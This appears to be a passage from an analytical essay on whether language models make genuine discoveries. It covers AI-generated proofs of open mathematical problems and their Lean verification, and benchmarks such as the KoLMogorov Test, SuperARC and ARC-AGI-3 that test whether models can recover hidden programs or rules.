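Failure would be hard to interpret, because these models are small and nearly all physicists of the time failed too. Talkie's developers also trained a modern twin with the same design and the same amount of computation. If the twin can't follow a derivation in relativity even after reading textbooks, the old model's failure is weak evidence about whether models can make discoveries. The supply of historical text also limits how large an old model can be. The Decoder reports an early estimate of just over a trillion usable tokens, enough for a model on a par with GPT-3.5, which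 dates from 2022. A more practical experiment would test models with different cutoff dates on many smaller discoveries, and compare how often they find each one before and after it enters the training text.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved math problems avoid much of this contamination because no text contains their answers. They test something different from the orbits, since a conjecture doesn't come with outputs from a hidden program. The models involved are also trained with more than next-token prediction, including reinforcement learning, so their successes don't show what prediction alone can achieve. But those successes are relevant to Misra's wider claim that models don't produce new ideas.

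In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested five models on 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one with a proof and one with a counterexample, and the other four models solved none (Epoch AI, 2026, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

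The score of 2 out of 68 probably understates how often the model can find a proof, because the model also had to translate each proof into Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them through a much larger release by OpenAI.

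On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372. On those figures, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model didn't succeed mainly by searching for exceptions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt.

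Verification of the results is uneven. Leech and colleagues found that 42% had a complete Lean proof, and that by October 10 nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Lean would accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes the repository's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and repaired 14 others.

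OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, includes a proof in a paper and a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a Cambridge study which found that the two proofs differ. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem.

Human understanding of the proofs is further behind. On October 7, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. In late November, the release's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture was still unchecked, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report. It is reasonable to accept that the model proved many open statements, because the Lean proofs and the independent Epoch AI test both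 support this, but the exact number is still uncertain.

### Proving a statement and finding a framework

In all these cases, people had already stated the problem in terms that mathematicians understood. Einstein, by contrast, had to decide which assumptions about space and time to give up. Misra also separates these two kinds of problem. Columbia University's list of his writing includes two essays from 2026, *AI Can Prove Theorems. It Can't Pick Which Ones Matter* (February) and *A Proof Is a Long Multiplication* (May). Misra grants in the first title that AI can prove theorems, so the autumn's proofs don't contradict it. OpenAI gave its model the 4,000 problems, so the release didn't test whether the model can pick them.

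Multiplication is a better comparison for checking a proof than for finding one. The rules of long multiplication determine every step, so following them gives the answer. The rules of logic allow a huge number of next steps and don't indicate which ones lead to the theorem. If finding a proof only required following known steps for long enough, these problems would not have stayed open for decades.

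Some of the recent proofs depend heavily on earlier human work. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical basis. Five physicists accepted the result on November 10 after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem, although they don't claim to fully understand the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that no such starting point exists for the other half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". 72news.ru reports that Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that used Anthropic's Claude largely a victory of human mathematics,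 because it relies on structures that people built.

Models rely on earlier work, but so did Einstein, who took the geometry for general relativity from 19th-century mathematicians. A better test is whether a model brings in a way of thinking that the problem's literature lacked. There are early signs of this. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. On November 23 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about which algebraic expressions a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and suggests that AI is now creating general mathematical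 tools. The Anthropic proof has passed three independent computer checkers, but there is no public record yet of a full review by mathematicians.

If experts confirm that the shared framework is new and came from the models, it will be the best evidence so far against the view that models can prove results but go no further, though the models would still have built it to settle questions that people had asked. To test the claim in Misra's title, a laboratory could let a model choose its own conjectures, publish them without selecting the best, and see which ones mathematicians take up.

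## Writing the program down as code

Vafa and colleagues' network could output only coordinates, so they had to look for a formula that fit its predictions. A language model can write a formula as code, so researchers can check whether it writes the correct one.

### Scoring a program by its length

A program can reproduce its data by simply printing them. For the sixteen numbers that come from x → 5x + 3 mod 16, a Python program that does this is

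```
print(1,8,11,10,5,12,15,14,9,0,3,2,13,4,7,6)
```

and one that uses the rule is

```
x=1
for i in range(16):print(x);x=(5*x+3)%16
```

The list and the loop are both 44 characters long, counting the line break, so length is a reason to prefer the loop only when the sequence is longer. Over two cycles, the list grows to 82 characters, while the loop stays at 44.

*The KoLMogorov Test* scores models by the length of the programs they write. A model receives a sequence of numbers and has to write the shortest program that outputs it. The real sequences came from Wikipedia text, human DNA and speech recordings in three encodings, usually cut into pieces of 128 bytes. The researchers also made synthetic sequences by running random programs in a small language they designed. One such program might take the numbers from 1 to 20, reverse them, and interleave them with a repeated 7.

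Accuracy is the share of sequences that the model's program reproduces exactly. For correct programs, a second score is the program's compressed length divided by the size of the sequence after compression with gzip, a common compression tool. A value below 1 means the compressed program is shorter than the compressed sequence.

| Model | Accuracy, synthetic data | Length relative to gzip, synthetic data | Accuracy, real data |
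|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), prompted | 8.5% | 2.48 | 1.4–8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion), prompted | 33.3% | 2.18 | 6.5–35.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 44.7% | 1.65 | 36.4–83.8% |
| Trained on the small language (1.5 billion) | 84.5% | 0.57 | 0.1% or less |
| Trained on the small language (8 billion) | 92.5% | 0.56 | 0.1% or less |

The small trained models did far better than GPT-4o on synthetic data because they were trained on a million pairs of programs and outputs from the same source as the test. The prompted models wrote Python and had no such training. The program lengths aren't quite comparable either, because the researchers compressed the Python programs with gzip, which works poorly on short code, and encoded the trained models' programs with a scheme designed for their small language.

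GPT-4o reached up to 83.8% accuracy on real data, mostly by copying the input into its programs. When the researchers inspected correct programs by GPT-4o and the largest Llama model, more than 95% of those for real data repeated the input in some form, compared with 20% for synthetic data. Nobody knows a short program that produces 128 bytes of speech, and there may not be one. Only the synthetic data therefore test whether a model can recover a program, while the real data test compression. The prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

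Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, penalise copying directly. They asked models for a formula that reproduces each of 100 short binary sequences, and scored the answers as

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100.

Here ρ₃ is the share of answers that copy the sequence, ρ₂ the share that list the positions of the 1s, and ρ₁ the share that are correct in some other way. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the answers are simple compared with the sequences. A model that copied every sequence would score only about 0.008.

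The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042 by listing positions every time. Claude 3.5 scored 0.033 and found a formula of the more valuable kind for 6% of the sequences. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, among the newest models tested, all scored 0.000 because every answer they gave was wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have got worse at this kind of reasoning.

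That conclusion seems too strong. Printing the sequence would have counted as correct, and these models can surely print a short string. They may have attempted real formulas and made mistakes, which scores lower than printing the sequence. The researchers' own method, which uses the results of running a very large number of small programs, scored a perfect 1.000. They say it excels "by design", and they also use it to measure how simple each answer is.

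Language models scored much higher on sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised sequences and leave these results out of the main score. Another possible explanation is that rules about whole numbers are easier to express as formulas. Testing models on sequences from familiar kinds of rule with randomly chosen constants would help separate these explanations, because a model couldn't have memorised the particular numbers.

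### Programs of a familiar kind

The small trained models wrote programs well only for data like their training data. A system for tables of numerical data has a similar limit. In *From Data to Program*, Klüttermann, Ding and Akoglu (2026) trained a 32.5-million-parameter transformer to read a dataset and write, in a single pass, a program that generates more data like it.

The programs come from three families. The first produces bell-shaped clusters, the second computes each variable from other variables plus noise, and the third combines a separate distribution for each column with a description of how the columns depend on each other. The network first chooses one of several hundred templates, such as "three clusters in five dimensions", and then fills in all of its blanks at once. It learned from 54 million programs and samples of their output.

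After the network writes a program, gradient descent can adjust the program's numbers to fit the data better, without changing the network's weights. This reduced the average distance between real and generated data from 0.00546 to 0.00056, on a measure where identical distributions score zero. When the adjustment started from random numbers in the same template, the distance was 0.00307, so the close fit was partly due to the network's first guess.

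The distance after adjustment rose to 1.82 on datasets from outside the training families, which had features such as unfamiliar numbers of clusters. Klüttermann and colleagues note that the adjustment can't add new structure to a program. If the templates stop at ten clusters, no choice of numbers will produce an eleventh, just as Lee and colleagues' counting program could never output 7.

A close match to the data doesn't show that the network wrote the right program. In the family where variables depend on each other, the network scored 0.59 at finding which variable feeds into which, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.39. The task is hard partly because different programs can generate the same data. If two variables follow bell curves and are correlated, a program that computes the second from the first can produce the same data as one that computes the first from the second.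 Only intervening on a variable, which Pearl distinguishes from observing it, would tell the two programs apart.

### Rules that work at a larger scale

Code has an advantage over a fitted surface when new inputs are much larger than the examples. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated software project. The project's state is a few counts, including bugs and "debt" (work the team has put off). Actions such as shipping a feature change these counts. One rule adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs.

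A language model with 7 billion parameters received recorded transitions (state, action and next state) and had to write the rules as a program. A small neural network and a method that copies the nearest stored example learned from the same 1,000 transitions. The next table gives the share of test transitions that each method predicted exactly.

| Method | Familiar range | Ten times larger |
|---|---:|---:|
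| Code written from examples | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Nearest stored example | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Code written from a description of the rules | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the familiar range, the code was barely better than the neural network. At ten times the scale, the code did just as well as before and the other two methods got nothing right. This fits Chollet's contrast between program synthesis and interpolation, since a program that divides the debt by four works whether the debt is 8 or 80.

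The code was still wrong more than half the time. Schwoebel and colleagues blame the data, because the random actions that produced the examples rarely built up enough debt to show how it affects the bugs. They point out that using a more capable model didn't help, since a 30-billion-parameter model scored only 0.33 and a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model 0.43.

The data can't fully explain the failure to find the right program. Of the three models, the 30-billion-parameter one fitted the examples best, but its code reproduced only about 90% of them. The simulated project has no randomness, so the mismatches show that the code is wrong. A better learner would have rejected it, even if the examples weren't enough to identify the right program.

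Writing code can be difficult even when the rules are known. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model received complete descriptions of the rules. Its code was always right with four interacting rules, but only 53% of the time with eight and 15% with sixteen.

The choice of test cases also matters. With 10,000 stored transitions, the nearest-example method reproduced all eight of its simulated runs exactly, but it got only 30% right on cases chosen to exercise every branch of the rules. A method can therefore predict long runs perfectly from memorised cases if the runs keep returning to familiar states.

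### Choosing the examples

A learner that can choose its own inputs needs fewer examples. For a rule of the form ax + c mod 16, the outputs at 0 and 1 are c and a + c mod 16, so those two inputs are always enough to find the rule. Two different inputs picked at random are enough only if one is even and the other odd, which happens a little over half the time.

Schwoebel and colleagues tried this on the software project with a list of 108 possible rules. One unknown was the number the debt is divided by. Dividing by 4 and dividing by 5 give the same rounded result until the debt reaches 4, so a learner has to let debt build up before it can tell them apart. A method that chose actions to split the remaining candidate rules found the right one after 11.2 transitions on average. Random actions took 14.7, and for two of the five hidden rules they never produced the necessary evidence within the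 step limit. No language model wrote code in this experiment, so it shows only that better examples would help a learner that already has the right rule on its list.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, applied the same idea to programs written by language models. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample many candidate programs from the language model and group those that give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs.
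2. Choose the input whose output should reduce the uncertainty about the right group the most.
3. Ask for the true output and discard every program that gives a different one.
4. Repeat until one group has more than half the probability, and return a program from it.

Suppose the language model initially gives the right group a probability p of at most one half, and every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits of information. An exact version of the method then stops after at most

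⌊(1/γ) log₂ (1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions. With p = 1/1,000 and γ = 1, that is nine. The bound resembles the one for Solomonoff's mixture, where an N-bit program allows at most N wrong guesses, but here the language model's sense of which programs are plausible takes the place of program length.

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a set of 1,114 Python functions with their names removed, and allowed 30 examples for each function. They compared it with an agent in which the language model chose its own questions. The method was more accurate than the agent for five of the six models. With ten examples at the start, the largest gain was from 11.3% to 33.2%, while the one model that did worse fell from 26.4% to 22.6%. The best result overall was 41.5%. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so these results are poor estimates of what the strongest current models could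 do.

Asking the most informative question mainly reduced the number of questions needed, since other ways of choosing questions reached about the same accuracy. Many errors came from the language models' overconfidence, since the group they initially favoured was right far less often than its probability implied. Chan and Cotterell prove that the exact method returns a wrong group only if that group started with a higher probability than the right one and fits every answer received. A language model that strongly favours a wrong program may therefore stop asking before it sees the example that would refute that program.

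Experimenters can also give the learner more than final outputs. In *The Shape of a Program*, Ghanem and Finkbeiner (2026) train networks to write a program from the sequence of states it passes through. This sequence reveals much of the procedure, as do the intermediate steps in Kim and Suzuki's parity experiments. Ghanem and Finkbeiner's networks often wrote programs that were valid but shorter than the originals.

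### Hidden rules in puzzles and games

ARC-AGI, designed by Chollet, is the best-known public test of rule inference. In its first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't succeed by learning one rule well.

The answer to an ARC puzzle is a grid, not a program, so a correct answer shows at most that the solver predicted the rule's output. Schwoebel and colleagues trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for each puzzle, using variations of that puzzle's examples. Accuracy on 40 puzzles rose from 2% to 10%, but stayed at 2% when they scrambled the example outputs. The model had therefore learned something about the rules, though it scored far below dedicated ARC solvers and never wrote the rules as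 code.

ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, so it chooses its own examples, as in Chan and Cotterell's experiments. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

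A harness is the software that passes observations from the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models, and the foundation treats its score as the one to compare. The Provider Adapter harness adds features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the earlier text and observations the model can still use.

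Either score is strong evidence that a current model can act on rules that nobody has told it. But the score measures how well the model plays, and a player can win by learning which moves work in which situations without being able to state the rules in full. To test whether the model has recovered the rules explicitly, an examiner could ask it to write a simulator of the game and compare that with the real game in situations that never came up during play.

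### Dividing the credit

Many systems let a language model write a program, run it, look at the result and revise the program. If the final version is right, it is debatable whether the transformer recovered the program or whether the success is due to the search and the interpreter that ran the code.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues favour the search. They argue that language models can progress further only if they are combined with symbolic methods, and that developers are already adding such methods, often without acknowledging it. Some of Schwoebel and colleagues' results fit this view. They gave two models 40 Python problems with tests that could check every answer. The weaker model solved 57% of them in one attempt, and 50% after training on its own tested solutions. When it could also check its answers and retry up to five times, it solved 65%. It averaged 2.65 checks per problem,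 compared with 1.45 for the stronger model. However, the same tests guided the retries and decided the final score, so part of the gain came from having more attempts.

The case for crediting the model is that an interpreter contains no information about the hidden rule. Given random text, it would reject nearly all of it and recover nothing. Keeping the one program that works out of k attempts supplies at most log₂ k bits, or about 2.3 bits for five attempts. There are about 10⁸⁷ possible strings as long as the 44-character loop, so a handful of tests would almost certainly not have found it without a good proposal. An error message carries more information than a pass or a fail, but it only describes what the model's own program did.

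That count overstates the model's achievement, though, because most of those strings aren't valid Python. A search limited to rules of the form ax + c mod 16 needs to try only 256 programs. A model that found the right constants once in 1,000 attempts would do worse than this search. The search methods in Zenil and colleagues' 48-generator experiment had the same kind of advantage, since their list of candidates included every answer. The model contributes most when nobody could have written such a list in advance.

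Access to an interpreter also doesn't guarantee improvement. In one experiment in *The KoLMogorov Test*, a small trained model received the result of each line of its program before writing the next. Its accuracy rose from 6.5% to 8.7% on audio but fell from 86.6% to 75.9% on synthetic data. It was trained only on correct programs, so it had no examples of repairing a mistake.

It seems fair to say that a transformer recovered a program if it proposed the right structure within a few attempts and the tests only helped it choose among them. If the system had to try millions of candidates, most of the credit belongs to the search. Credit for the ARC-AGI-3 scores is harder to divide between the model and the software around it. Changing that software raised the same model's score by 37 points. But the software managed the model's context, which doesn't by itself supply the rules of a game, so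 it more likely let the model use what it had already observed.

The interpreter runs the loop, so the model can get a million steps right without being able to carry them out itself. Its success therefore isn't evidence of mechanistic recovery.

These systems are weaker evidence about Misra's narrower claim, which concerns training on outputs. The small models in *The KoLMogorov Test* were trained on a million written programs and Klüttermann and colleagues' network on 54 million, while general language models were trained on a great deal of human-written code. Their successes refute the idea that transformers can only imitate outputs, but they don't show that a network trained only on programs' outputs would learn to write programs.
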